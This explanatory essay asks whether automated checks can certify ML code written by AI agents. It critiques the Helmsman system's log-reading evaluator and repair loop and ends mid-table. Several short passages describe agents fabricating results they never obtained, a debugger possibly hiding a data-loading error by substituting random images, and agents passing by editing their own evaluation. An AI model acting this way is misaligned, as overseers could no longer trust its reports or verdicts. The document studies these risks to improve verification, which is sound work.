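# Can automated checks certify machine-learning code written by AI agents?

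## What it would mean to certify machine-learning code

Machine-learning code fits a model to data. Its main product is the model's weights, a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they are right. AI agents, which are language models that plan, write and run programs over many steps, now produce whole machine-learning systems, and sometimes another automated step decides whether the result is acceptable. Helmsman, for example, writes code for training a model across many institutions and certifies it after an agent reads the logs of a short simulation. How far such a certification can be trusted depends on what "correct" means for machine-learning code and on what the check could have missed.

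### How training works

A training program repeats a short loop. Take one that learns to tell X-rays showing pneumonia from healthy ones. It draws a batch of labelled images, runs them through the model and gets a prediction for each. A loss function turns the predictions and the true labels into a single number, which is large when the predictions are bad. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves each weight a small step the other way:

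w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

w stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The optimizer is the part of the program that makes this update. After many updates, the program evaluates the model on images it was not trained on and reports a figure such as accuracy.

Federated learning spreads this loop over many devices or institutions, the clients, which keep their data to themselves. One round goes as follows. A server sends the current weights to the clients. Each client runs the training loop on its own data for a while and sends back its new weights, or the change in them. The server then combines what it has received into a new shared model, a step known as aggregation. A common rule is an average in which each client counts in proportion to its data:

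w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

where client k holds n_k of the n records in total. Suppose a hospital with 900 records sends back 0.2 for some weight, and a clinic with 100 records sends back 0.8. The weighted average is 0.26. A program that leaves out the record counts arrives at 0.5. Nothing crashes, the next round begins, and accuracy will probably still climb.

### Silent bugs

The missing record counts are a silent bug, a fault that raises no error, so the program finishes and gives a plausible but wrong result. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes a real one. A user of Keras, the high-level interface to Google's TensorFlow library, trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy, saved it to disk and then reloaded it. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as before training, because reloading had changed the weights. No message appeared. The model and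 its four data points served only to demonstrate the bug. In a large project, the same fault might lower accuracy by a few points, and the user might well look for the mistake in their own code.

*Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) gives the best count of such faults. It covers 1,000 fixed bugs, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and Deeplearning4j, which are frameworks for building training programs. Of these bugs, 514 caused crashes, 243 (24.3%) produced wrong behaviour without a crash, and most of the rest stopped the framework from installing. Of the 243, 115 corrupted an intermediate value, 105 gave wrong predictions and 23 built the wrong model structure. The share was slightly higher among bugs that appeared during training, at 28% (154 of 551).

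These bugs are in frameworks, though, not in the programs that people or agents write on top of them. The count also includes only bugs that somebody noticed, and a fault without an error message is easier to overlook, so the true share of silent bugs is probably higher than a quarter. However, 13 of the 243 bugs counted as silent produced a wrong exception message, which makes the count slightly too high. The proportions also vary by sample. *An Empirical Study on Bugs Inside PyTorch* (2023) put crashes at 35% of PyTorch's bugs, compared with 42% in Chen and colleagues' PyTorch sample. Tambon and colleagues kept only 77 silent bugs from 1,168 closed Keras reports, but this ratio doesn't estimate how common silent bugs are, because they included only faults that were reproducible, had been fixed, and were judged silent by three reviewers.

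The typical silent bugs in the code that users write are mundane. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) lists a layer that is defined but never called, an optimizer that is missing some of the weights, and a model that mixes up the examples in a batch with steps in time. With any of these bugs, the model still trains, but worse than it should.

### Why a wrong program is hard to spot

To judge whether an output is right, a tester needs an oracle to compare it with, such as a known answer, a trusted program or a rule. An accountant can supply one for a payroll program, but a training program usually has none, because anyone who already knew the right weights would have no reason to train. Elaine Weyuker wrote about programs without oracles in 1982, and testers now call this the oracle problem.

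Substitutes exist, but they are fallible. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes misses, where a faulty program passes, from false alarms, where a correct one fails. The rule "accuracy must rise from one round to the next" can produce both. It would miss the averaging bug, and it would flag a healthy run that has already reached its best accuracy.

Comparing two training runs is difficult because training is random. The weights usually start from random values and the program shuffles its data, so the same correct code can produce different weights each time it runs. Rounding adds to the differences because computers keep a limited number of digits, which makes the order of addition matter. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different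 order each time. A tester therefore has to allow some difference between runs, but a tolerance that is too tight fails correct programs and one that is too loose misses bugs. Chen and colleagues warn that randomness produces both errors when testers compare one framework with another. *Plumbline* (2026), by Wen, Wang and colleagues, describes a system that Amazon uses to validate the training of language models. To set the tolerance, they run the unchanged code twice, measure how far apart the results are, and put the alarm threshold above that difference. The check still misses bugs whose effects are smaller than the threshold.

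Machine-learning code is awkward to certify because a faulty program often still learns. Gradient descent lowers the loss with whatever layers and data it is given. If one layer never runs, the others adjust to its absence. Wen and colleagues point out that the training loss, which most people watch, shows whether the model is fitting the text it receives but not whether it is receiving the right text. Suppose a chatbot should learn only from the assistant's side of each conversation, but a bug includes the user's side as well. The loss will still fall while the model learns to write users' questions. The final score is little help either, because an accuracy of 91% looks respectable to anyone who does not know that the correct program would have reached 94%.

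### Five things "correct" can mean

People who call machine-learning code correct may be making any of five claims. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with the averaging bug as a test case.

| Claim | What would support it | Can the averaging bug get past? |
|---|---|---|
| It runs | A runtime check: the program finishes without exceptions or error messages | Yes |
| It shows no known symptom | Log heuristics: rules of thumb about training output, such as "accuracy must change between rounds" | Yes, if accuracy still climbs |
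| It agrees with a reference | The results match those of a reference implementation, a separate program that people trust | Only if the test clients all hold equally many records, or the reference has the same fault |
| It satisfies a written specification | Tests or a proof against a precise statement of what the program must do | With a proof, only if the specification leaves the weighting open |
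| It does what the user wanted | Knowledge of the user's purpose | No, if the user wanted the weighting |

The order ranks claims by how much they assert, not by how much evidence supports them. A claim that code satisfies a specification may rest on three hand-picked tests, while a claim that it agrees with a reference may rest on a million comparisons. In that case, the more modest claim is better supported.

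A specification also defines what counts as a bug. Some federated systems deliberately weight every client equally, and for them 0.5 is the right answer in the example above. Without a written rule, no check can distinguish the mistake from the design choice.

Nobody knows the right weights for a model, so it is largely impossible to write a specification for a complete training run. Wen and colleagues require only that a complete run follow its published recipe and train stably to the end. Parts of the run can be specified more precisely. For example, a run that resumes from a saved state should start from exactly that state, bit for bit, and the loss should be the average over exactly the words that the model is supposed to learn from. Much of the progress in validating training code consists of finding more requirements that are precise enough to check.

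The last step on the scale, from the specification to the user's wishes, is different because the specification itself can be wrong. Averaging by record count gives the hospital with 900 records nine times the weight of the clinic with 100. If the user started the project only to serve the clinic's patients, a program that averages exactly as specified may still give them a poor model, and no check against the specification will detect the problem.

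### Two classical limits

People who argue about checking software often cite two old results, and both are easy to apply too broadly. The first is a remark by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), that testing can be used to reveal bugs but "never to show their absence". He was thinking of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers, which allows 2^54 different multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them over its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which, so all had to be right.

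A training program has far more possible inputs than the multiplier, because each input is an entire dataset plus the random numbers of the run. Larger programs are also less likely to be correct. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. A system of a hundred components, each 99% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

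Correctness can sometimes be established despite Dijkstra's remark. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out that when a program has few possible inputs, a tester can try them all, which amounts to a proof. Dijkstra's conclusion concerned black boxes, which a tester can only feed inputs and observe. He advised looking inside and reasoning from the program's structure, and a few pages later he proved a small loop correct for every input it could receive.

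The other result is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It concerns properties of what programs do when they run, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program computes weighted averages correctly could also tell whether any program A stops on a given input, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. To test A, one would write a new program that runs A on that input and then, if A stops, computes a weighted average correctly. The new program is correct exactly when A stops, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether A stops.

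So a universal bug detector is impossible. But the theorem is about all programs at once, and it doesn't rule out proving that this particular server averages correctly for every set of updates its clients might send. A checker also doesn't have to decide every case. It can sometimes return "don't know", accept only programs in a restricted form, or require the author to supply a proof with the code, since checking a finished proof is mechanical. The last option looks attractive when the author is an AI agent that can work on the proof for as long as it takes. The proof shows only that the code satisfies a written specification, though, and somebody still has to get the specification right.

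### Certification in aviation

Some industries already certify software under established rules, and commercial aviation is the clearest case. For about two decades, the standard DO-178B was the main route to regulatory approval for software on commercial aircraft, according to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*. Its successor, DO-178C, dates from December 2011. The US regulator, the FAA, recognises DO-178C in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. The standard sets objectives, describes activities that can meet them, and specifies the evidence a developer must produce to show that they have been met.

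How much evidence is required depends on what a failure could do. Level A software, whose failure could bring down the aircraft, must meet 71 objectives, while Level D software, whose failure would be a minor nuisance, must meet 26. Developers write down the requirements and trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, so that every line has a purpose. For 30 of the Level A objectives, someone other than the author of an item must verify it. The standard states, "Verification is not simply testing", in a passage quoted in *Relation to safety standards* by the toolmaker AbsInt.

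Each requirement in DO-178C concerns something an assessor can inspect, such as whether the developer reviewed the software requirements. None measures correctness directly, and there is little hard evidence on how well compliance predicts safe software. An aviation certificate is therefore a judgement that the developer followed and documented a disciplined process, not a proof that the software is correct.

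The aviation rules also cover checking tools, under a companion standard, DO-330. According to Rapita Systems, which sells such tools, a developer who relies on a tool's output without verifying it must first qualify the tool by producing evidence that it is dependable. Qualification has five levels, with the strictest requirements for tools that could insert an error into flight software and lighter ones for tools that could only fail to detect an error. Tools for mathematical verification are not exempt. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study of whether such tools could be qualified at all, since few ever had been. An AI agent that reads training logs and approves the code, with nobody rechecking its verdict, could also fail to detect an error. In aviation, a developer would have to qualify the agent before relying on its approval.

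## Helmsman: federated learning code approved by an agent that reads its logs

In *Helmsman*, Li, Funk and Saeed of Eindhoven University of Technology describe a team of language-model agents that turns a written request into a complete federated learning system. They published the paper in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They describe a program that passes the last stage as "autonomously certified as not only executable but also semantically correct". This claim ranks at least as high as "it satisfies a written specification" on the scale above. They support it with a short simulation and an agent that reads the output.

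### From a request to a program

The user's request describes the application and its devices, the data that each client holds, and the model and measure of success. One request in the paper's benchmark is for a photo-sorting app on 15 smartphones, with the images split very unevenly across the phones and test accuracy as the measure. A planning agent searches the web and a collection of research papers, then drafts a plan. A second agent labels the draft complete or incomplete, and incomplete drafts go back to the user with a note on what is missing. Coding starts only after the user approves the plan.

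The approval step is an easy way to catch misunderstandings, but the plan is too loose to serve as a specification. Under the second agent's instructions, a plan can be complete without exact layer configurations or parameter values. A user can therefore approve "an aggregation method that is robust to noisy labels" without seeing the aggregation formula.

A supervisor agent then divides the plan into four modules, each with its own coder agent and tester agent. The task module loads the data and defines the model. The client module handles local training, the strategy module contains the aggregation rule, and the server module runs the rounds and evaluates the shared model. Work on the server module starts only once the task and strategy modules are stable. Finally, an orchestrator agent writes the script that runs everything together.

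The coders' prompts contain templates with the function names and signatures that Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, requires. This removes a class of mistakes and makes the output uniform. On one task, Helmsman produced the same file structure in three runs, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code produced three different ones. Li and colleagues present this as reproducibility, though two programs with identical file structures can still aggregate model updates differently.

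### The repair loop

Modules that work separately may fail together, so the last stage runs the whole program. Flower simulates the clients for five rounds and records a log. An evaluator agent first does a runtime check, looking for exceptions and other signs of a crash. If it finds none, it applies log heuristics, which the paper calls "semantic correctness verification", to look for problems such as training metrics that don't change, rounds in which no client takes part, and a model that diverges.

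If the program fails at either level, the evaluator writes an error report. A debugger agent receives the report and the code and returns corrected files, and the simulation runs again. The loop ends when a version passes both levels. After ten failed repairs, the system stops and refers the problem to a person.

Li and colleagues kept the simulation short to save computing time. They argue that five rounds are "typically sufficient to expose critical runtime and integration errors". This is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the test establishes semantic correctness.

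### What the evaluator agent gets to see

The appendix includes the evaluator's full prompt. The agent receives the program's return code, which shows whether it ended normally, plus the last 5,000 characters of its output and the last 3,000 characters of its error output. To pass, a run must complete several rounds, show a loss or accuracy that changes, and contain no error text. Clients must also take part, so the log must not contain "0 results" in aggregation. The prompt also includes a warning that a run can fail even if it finishes and prints a summary, which is sensible because programs often catch their own exceptions, print a message and carry on.

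Divergence is missing from the list, although the main text includes it among the problems the second level detects. The prompt only requires the metrics to change, so a run whose loss rises in every round meets that requirement. The evaluator is a language model and might flag a rising loss anyway, especially since the prompt's example of a successful run mentions "decreasing loss values", but it has no instruction to fail such a run.

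The number of rounds doesn't match either. The main text gives five, but the server template, the run script template and the example verdict all give three. With three rounds, the agent has only a handful of numbers for judging whether training works.

Some of those numbers may describe a single client. The server template scores the shared model on test data from partition 0, which is the first client's share, although a comment in the template calls it a centralized test set. In one benchmark task, four clients hold four kinds of picture: art, clip art, product photos and real-world photos. A program whose model worked well for the first client but badly for the other three could still get a good server score. Clients also evaluate the model on their own data, so the log may contain broader figures, but the prompt does not include an instruction to compare them.

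A larger gap is that the evaluator never receives the code, the approved plan or the user's request. It can recognise a run with visible problems, but it can't check whether a run that looks normal did what the user asked. It would easily pass the averaging bug from the previous section, because the clients respond, the loss changes and no error appears. It might also pass a program that trains on the wrong dataset. In the paper, the request for the ninth task specifies CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, while the results table lists CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. This is probably a slip in the write-up, but unless the program printed the name of its dataset, an agent reading the log would have had trouble telling which one it had used.

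The program being tested also produces the evidence used to approve it. Agents wrote the functions that compute loss and accuracy, and the debugger can rewrite them because it receives all five code files, though not the plan. If the images fail to load because of a wrong file path, the debugger could correct the path or substitute random images, and either change would make the line "Error loading data" disappear. Li and colleagues report no such substitution, and their prompt doesn't encourage it, but agents do behave in comparable ways. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) examines agents whose tools, such as databases and file systems, return faulty results. Between 6% and 26% of the affected runs ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained. A second model that checked the agent against structured tool outputs reduced the problem.

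Some later federated systems give agents less control over acceptance. In *FedReady* (2026), agents propose code and data adapters, but the runtime controls acceptance, using execution checks and evidence from each site. *Auto-FL-Research* (Roth, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent search for better federated algorithms, but restricts which code it may edit and fixes the evaluation in advance. This prevents the agent from passing by changing the evaluation, although a fixed evaluation can still measure the wrong thing.

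### Sixteen passes out of sixteen

The Helmsman paper introduces AgentFL-Bench to test the system. The benchmark has 16 requests covering problems such as uneven data, slow connections and personalised models. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, received the same requests.

| System | Language model | Tasks passed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmsman | GPT-5.1 | 16 of 16 (100%) | $0.57 |
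| Helmsman | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 of 16 (100%) | $1.04 |
| Helmsman | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 13 of 16 (81.25%) | $2.09 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 16 (43.75%) | $1.70 |
| Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | $0.93 |

The second and fourth rows are the most informative pair, because both systems used the same model. Helmsman's templates, division of labour and repair loop apparently raised the number of passes from 7 to 16. The sample is small, though, with one outcome per task. A system that failed one task in six on average would still pass all 16 about 5% of the time.

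The definition of a pass matters more than the sample size. The paper marks each task "success" or "fail" without defining the terms or naming an independent judge. Flower's *Helmsman*, the readme published with the code, defines the success rate as the share of tasks for which a system produced executable code that "passed both runtime and semantic verification", the two levels of the repair loop. As far as the published account shows, nobody judged success independently of the evaluator agent.

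Helmsman keeps repairing a program until the evaluator accepts it or the repairs run out, so its 100% score means that the evaluator accepted a program for every task. Neither the paper nor the readme explains how the authors scored the programs from Claude Code and Codex. If they applied the same two checks, Helmsman had up to ten chances to adjust its code to the test that determined its score, while Claude Code and Codex may not have had access to that test.

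The amount of human help is unclear too. Li and colleagues report that Helmsman handled 62.5% of the tasks, or ten of the 16, without intervention. On their project page for the first version, Li, Funk and Saeed explain that the others needed people to resolve ambiguous plans or help with specialised code. They don't report how many of the later 16 passes were fully automatic. On the hardest task, a person also checked the finished code, because the researchers thought their quick simulations might miss criteria that matter in specialised research. That precaution was wise, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that passing the simulation certifies semantic correctness.

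### Accuracy after 100 rounds

The accuracy results are better evidence because they don't depend on the evaluator's opinion. Li and colleagues trained the systems for 100 rounds on most tasks. They then replaced Helmsman's aggregation strategy with established ones and kept the rest of the task configuration the same. The replacements were FedAvg, which takes an average weighted by record counts; FedProx, which discourages clients from drifting too far from the shared model; and a specialised method suited to the difficulty in question.

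Helmsman's strategies beat FedAvg on all 16 tasks and FedProx on 15. They beat the specialised methods on eight tasks and lost to them on the other eight. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of these wins and losses.

| Task | FedAvg | Specialised method | Helmsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new image categories over time | 16.38 | 28.56 | 51.04 |
| Images, few clients available per round | 42.14 | 46.17 | 48.43 |
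| Skin lesions, five hospitals | 55.43 | 63.62 | 63.80 |
| Photos on 15 phones, uneven data | 70.68 | 78.39 | 76.26 |
| Four kinds of picture, four clients | 52.94 | 57.68 | 53.47 |
| Choosing which images to label | 64.19 | 77.14 | 68.59 |
| Caltech101 images, uneven categories | 48.21 | 63.62 | 50.92 |

These figures rule out the crudest faults. A strategy that threw away the clients' updates would hardly beat FedAvg 16 times. The losses are harder to interpret. When Helmsman trails by 8.6 points on choosing images to label, it may have picked a weaker method, or it may have picked a good one and implemented it with a silent bug. The accuracy would look the same. (The largest loss, on Caltech101, deserves some caution for another reason: the specialised method's 63.62 also appears in the skin-lesion row, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

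The comparison also mainly covers the strategy module. If the baselines used the same generated code for loading data and computing accuracy, a fault in that code would affect every method's results and could leave the ranking unchanged. The paper does not specify whether the long runs kept the template that tests the server's model on one client's data.

Helmsman's most impressive result is on learning new categories over time, where models tend to forget the old ones. It combined two known remedies by having clients retrain on stored examples and training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. It scored 51.04%, far ahead of the 34.89% for TARGET, the best of the other methods. This was the task on which a person reviewed the final code. An unexpectedly high score needs such review as much as a low one, since accuracy also rises when test data leak into training. Nothing in the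 paper suggests that this happened here.

### Why running the code helps

The loop is still useful. About half of the framework bugs that Chen and colleagues counted caused crashes, and a crash message often points to the faulty line. Without running its code, an agent would have to predict such failures by rereading it. The simulation is also quick and cheap. With GPT-5.1, Helmsman averaged about 12 minutes and 57 cents in model fees per task.

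The clearest measurement comes from a different system, iML (Le, Le and colleagues, 2026), whose agents write programs for contests like those on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the most accurate predictions. Like Helmsman, iML runs its programs and sends failures to a debugging agent. After running the data-preparation code, it also compares the shape and type of the output with a written specification of the input the model requires.

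Le and colleagues varied the number of repair rounds on 20 contests. iML produced a valid entry 40% of the time with no repairs, 60% with one round and 90% with ten. Twenty rounds brought no further improvement and took 13% longer than ten. The share of entries that beat the median human competitor also rose, from 25% with no repairs to 45% with one round and 80% with ten. The benchmark scored the predictions against answers that iML had not seen, so code that merely looked healthy to a checking agent would have gained nothing. Helmsman's success rate lacks this independent check. The results show that a repair loop can improve programs as well as increase the number that pass.

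Other results from the same study show that a successful run is weak evidence of quality. iML normally looks up methods that suit the task. Without that step, it still produced valid entries 90% of the time, but only 50% beat the human median, down from 80%. When it did not examine the actual data, 80% of entries were valid and only 30% beat the median. Most of these weaker programs probably contained poor choices rather than bugs in the strict sense, but checking whether they ran to the end barely detected the decline. Le and colleagues acknowledge that execution "cannot prove all semantic properties of the pipeline".

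A contest to identify birds from recordings did not explain clearly how the audio files matched the labels. iML guessed wrong, and the program crashed, which at least revealed the error. If the wrong guess had paired every recording with some label, the program could have trained on the wrong answers and finished normally.

### Repairing until the checks pass

A loop that stops the first time the code passes its checks also has a statistical problem. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, independent of earlier attempts, and the checks pass every correct program and half of the incorrect ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for Helmsman.

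Out of 100 attempts, 20 are right and all of them pass. Of the 80 wrong ones, 40 also pass, which makes 60 accepted programs. The other 40 attempts fail and lead to another try. The chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.4^10, or about 0.0001, so about 99.99% of tasks count as successes even though two-thirds of the accepted programs are wrong.

In general, if p is the chance that an attempt is right, m the share of wrong programs that the checks miss, and k the number of attempts allowed:

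share of tasks that pass = 1 − ((1 − p) · (1 − m))^k

share of accepted programs that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) · m)

The second formula doesn't contain k, so although more attempts produce more passes, they don't make an accepted program more likely to be right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows more generally that when a system keeps drawing answers until an imperfect checker accepts one, the checker's false acceptances limit accuracy no matter how many attempts are allowed.

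Changing the assumptions gives a less obvious result.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Wrong programs that the checks miss | Tasks that pass within ten attempts | Accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 99.99% | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | 96.3% | 71% |
| 20% | 0% | 89.3% | 100% |
| 60% | 50% | over 99.99% | 75% |

In the first three rows, the programmer is equally good and only the checks improve, which lowers the success rate. Ranking these three systems by success rate would therefore put the one with the worst checks first.

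The loop still helps in the first row, where it raises the share of tasks that end with a correct program from 20% for a single unchecked attempt to about 33%. But the pass rate rises from 60% to 99.99% over the same ten attempts, which makes the improvement look much larger than it is.

Real repairs are not independent. Helmsman's debugger edits the previous version using an error report, so a later attempt should be more likely to run than a fresh one. But a silent bug never triggers a report, and the debugger's instructions are to fix only what is broken, so a wrong averaging formula in the first draft may well survive every repair. A fresh draft might get the formula right.

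The share of missed bugs can also change with the model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that when stronger models produce wrong outputs, those outputs pass fixed checks more often. Adding more language models as judges can make this problem worse if they share blind spots. In Helmsman's main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote and evaluated the code, so a misconception about federated learning could affect both the program and the verdict. When Li and colleagues switched to Sonnet 4.5, the number of passes rose from 13 to 16. The newer model probably writes better code, but its mistakes may also be harder to see in a log, and either effect would raise the success rate. Separating them would require putting known bugs into working programs and counting how many the evaluator misses, an experiment that the Helmsman paper does not report.

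## What flat metrics, missing clients and divergence reveal about the code

Helmsman's evaluator checks for flat metrics, missing clients and divergence. These symptoms are all worth checking for, but correct programs sometimes show them and many faulty programs don't. Li and colleagues did not measure how often either happens, but much of the answer can be inferred from how training and the Flower framework work, and published runs of standard methods supply some of the rest.

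### Flat metrics

If loss and accuracy are exactly the same after every round, the shared model is probably not changing. Several easy mistakes can keep these metrics constant. With a learning rate of zero, the update w − η · ∇L(w) is just w. A programmer may have frozen the weights (marked them as fixed) and forgotten to unfreeze them. A client may train properly but send back the weights it started with. Or the training may be fine while the evaluation function keeps scoring an old copy of the model. The rule "metrics must change" catches all of these mistakes, as long as the program always scores the model on the same examples.

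Accuracy can also stay flat in a correct program, especially when the data are imbalanced. If 90% of the test X-rays show healthy lungs, a model that has only learned to answer "healthy" scores exactly 90%, and it may take several rounds to classify any pneumonia case correctly. The loss usually changes earlier because it depends on the probabilities the model assigns, not only on which answer ranks highest. This program would therefore fail a check that requires both numbers to change but pass one that requires either to change. Helmsman's prompt specifies "changing loss/accuracy values", which leaves the choice to the evaluator.

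Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) report a starker case in *FedReason*, which compares standard aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with a system in which a language model rewrites the server's rule during training. In one setting, three of the ten clients were malicious and sent back their updates reversed and tripled. FedAvg, a standard rule that averages the clients' updates, finished at exactly 10.00% accuracy in both runs, the same as guessing among CIFAR-10's ten categories. To see why, suppose all clients hold equally many records and honest training would give each of them the same update U. The seven honest clients contribute 7U and the three attackers −9U, so the average is −0.2U and the server takes a small step backwards in every round. The FedAvg code was correct, but the rule was wrong for that situation, and an agent reading the log could easily mistake the result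 for a bug.

The rule can also miss a model that never changes if the test examples change between rounds. Suppose an untrained model gets 10% of answers right and is scored on 500 fresh random images after each round. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.1 · 0.9 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points, so the log might show 9.4%, 11.2% and 10.6%. All three scores would be identical in only about one in 500 runs.

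Federated programs can produce this effect unintentionally. In Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg* (2025), the server draws a new sample of clients before each evaluation. The sample includes all clients by default, but a program that evaluates on a third of them will give an unchanged model a different score each round, because each score comes from different clients' data. Training losses will also vary a little because each client shuffles its records. If a bug freezes every layer except the last, the metrics will still change because the last layer is being trained.

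A longer record helps. In one FedReason run, accuracy on 500 labelled images that the server kept for testing stayed between 13% and 23% for ten rounds, while the model predicted one category almost every time. Those numbers change, so they satisfy the rule. But at round 11 the language model read the history, traced the stagnation to how its own program weighted the clients in the last layer, and removed that weighting. It had ten rounds of figures and could inspect the weights directly, whereas Helmsman's evaluator has only the printed output from at most five rounds.

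### Missing clients

After each training round, a Flower server gives the aggregation rule a list of the clients' results and a list of failures. According to Flower's *Strategy* reference page, the rule can return nothing, for example if every client failed. The server then discards the round's updates and keeps the old model.

In Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.strategy* (2025), which contains a newer version of the training loop, the server replaces the model only if aggregation has produced a new one, but it continues to evaluation and the next round either way. A run in which no client ever succeeds can thus reach the end, print a heading for its final results and list the accuracy of the model it started with. In NVIDIA FLARE, a competing framework, the aggregation code in *Source code for nvflare.app_common.workflows.base_fedavg* raises an error when the list of results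 is empty. A runtime check is therefore enough to catch the fault in FLARE, but in Flower somebody has to read the log.

So it makes sense for Helmsman's evaluator to look for "0 results". But a simple script that searches for that text would reject a healthy run with ten clients, because "received 10 results" also contains "0 results". It could also miss a run with no replies, because Flower's newer FedAvg function returns before printing the count when the list of replies is completely empty. Neither problem necessarily affects Helmsman, whose templates use an older interface and whose evaluator is a language model that should read "10" correctly.

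The threshold is a bigger weakness. If only one of fifteen clients replies, the log shows 1 result and 14 failures, so a check for zero results passes. FedAvg averages whatever valid replies it has. With one reply, that client's share n_k / n is 1, and the new shared model is a copy of that client's model. Its metrics will change from round to round and may well improve.

If the other fourteen clients crashed, their error messages would probably violate Helmsman's separate rule against error text. But if a mistake in the selection code means the server only ever contacts one client, the log shows 1 result and 0 failures, and the run looks clean. The evaluator can't flag the mistake because it isn't given the plan or the request, so it has no record that the user wanted fifteen phones.

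Partial participation does happen by accident. In *Model aggregation before all clients have finished the round*, a post on Flower's discussion forum, a user describes a simulation that required five clients but started aggregating with two results and three failures. The user noticed because the program was set to raise an exception after any failure. But one of Flower's built-in rules, in *Source code for flwr.server.strategy.qfedavg*, accepts failures by default and sets the minimum number of training clients to one.

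A stricter threshold would help in some cases. Flower also offers a fault-tolerant version of FedAvg with a default minimum completion rate of 0.5, so if the server asks fifteen clients for results, at least eight must return them. But requiring a fixed minimum share of all clients would reject some correct programs. One of Helmsman's benchmark tasks allows only 30% of 15 devices to take part in each round. The London AI Centre documents jobs that only evaluate an existing model, where the fraction of clients used for training is set to zero and a correct run returns no training results.

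Results from every client are also weak evidence that the code is correct. Suppose the code ignores each client's number and loads the first client's data for all fifteen. The log would still show fifteen results and no failures in every round, even though the program never uses the other fourteen clients' data.

### Divergence

A model diverges when its updates keep making it worse. For example, a single weight w with the loss ½w² has gradient w, so each step with learning rate η multiplies the weight by (1 − η). With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight halves at every step and approaches the best value, 0. With a learning rate of 2.5, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, so its sign alternates and the loss grows by a factor of 2.25.

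If this continues, the numbers become too large for the computer to represent and turn into infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, short for "not a number". Bugs can also produce NaN directly, for example by averaging over an empty batch, which divides zero by zero. Any sum that contains NaN is also NaN, so a single client that sends NaN weights can ruin the shared model.

Helmsman's prompt has no rule about NaN, and the word "nan" in a log is not an error message. Flower's training loop doesn't test whether the numbers are finite, so a run can continue after they become NaN. A language model would very likely detect a column of NaNs. A script might not, because standard computer arithmetic treats NaN as unequal to everything, including itself, so a test for whether the loss changed since the last round would pass even if both values were NaN.

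A loss that rises without reaching NaN is easier to miss. If the update adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, the loss increases from the first round, but the run still satisfies the rule that metrics must change.

FedReason's server has a better safeguard, which checks the model's weights and so doesn't depend on what the program prints to the log. In every round, it rejects a new model that contains infinite or NaN values, or that has moved more than ten times as far as the client model that moved most. An ordinary weighted average can't move farther than the farthest client, so the limit leaves ample room for rules that take larger steps on purpose.

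Correct programs can also appear to diverge. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested FedAvgM, a version of FedAvg with momentum, in which the server carries part of its earlier steps into the next one. In all four settings with uneven data, its mean accuracy collapsed to between 11% and 20% around rounds 20 to 25, then recovered by round 30. After 60 rounds, its accuracy averaged 69.93% over the four settings, about the same as FedAvg's 69.81%. An evaluator that saw only the rounds of the collapse would probably have rejected the program. A test of only the first five rounds would have missed the collapse, and it would also miss a real bug that takes 20 rounds to appear.

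Smaller dips are common. In one of their runs with very uneven data, FedAvg's accuracy was 35.5%, 41.8%, 36.7% and 47.8% in four successive rounds, so a check that required accuracy to rise every round would have failed that run.

### A wrong average that passes all three checks

The averaging bug, in which the server ignores record counts, is a good test of the three heuristics because its effect can be worked out exactly in a model with a single weight, w. Client A has 100 records and a best weight of 0, and client B has 300 records and a best weight of 4. Each client's loss is ½(w − its best weight)². The shared model starts at w = 0, and in every round each client moves w halfway towards its own best weight before the server averages the two results.

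The averaged model then moves halfway towards the average of the two best weights. That average is (100 · 0 + 300 · 4) / 400 = 3 if it takes record counts into account and (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 if it doesn't.

correct: w ← w + ½(3 − w)

faulty: w ← w + ½(2 − w)

The true loss is the average over all 400 records:

L(w) = ¼ · ½w² + ¾ · ½(w − 4)² = 1.5 + ½(w − 3)²

| Round | Correct weight | Correct program's loss | Faulty weight | Faulty program's loss |
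|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
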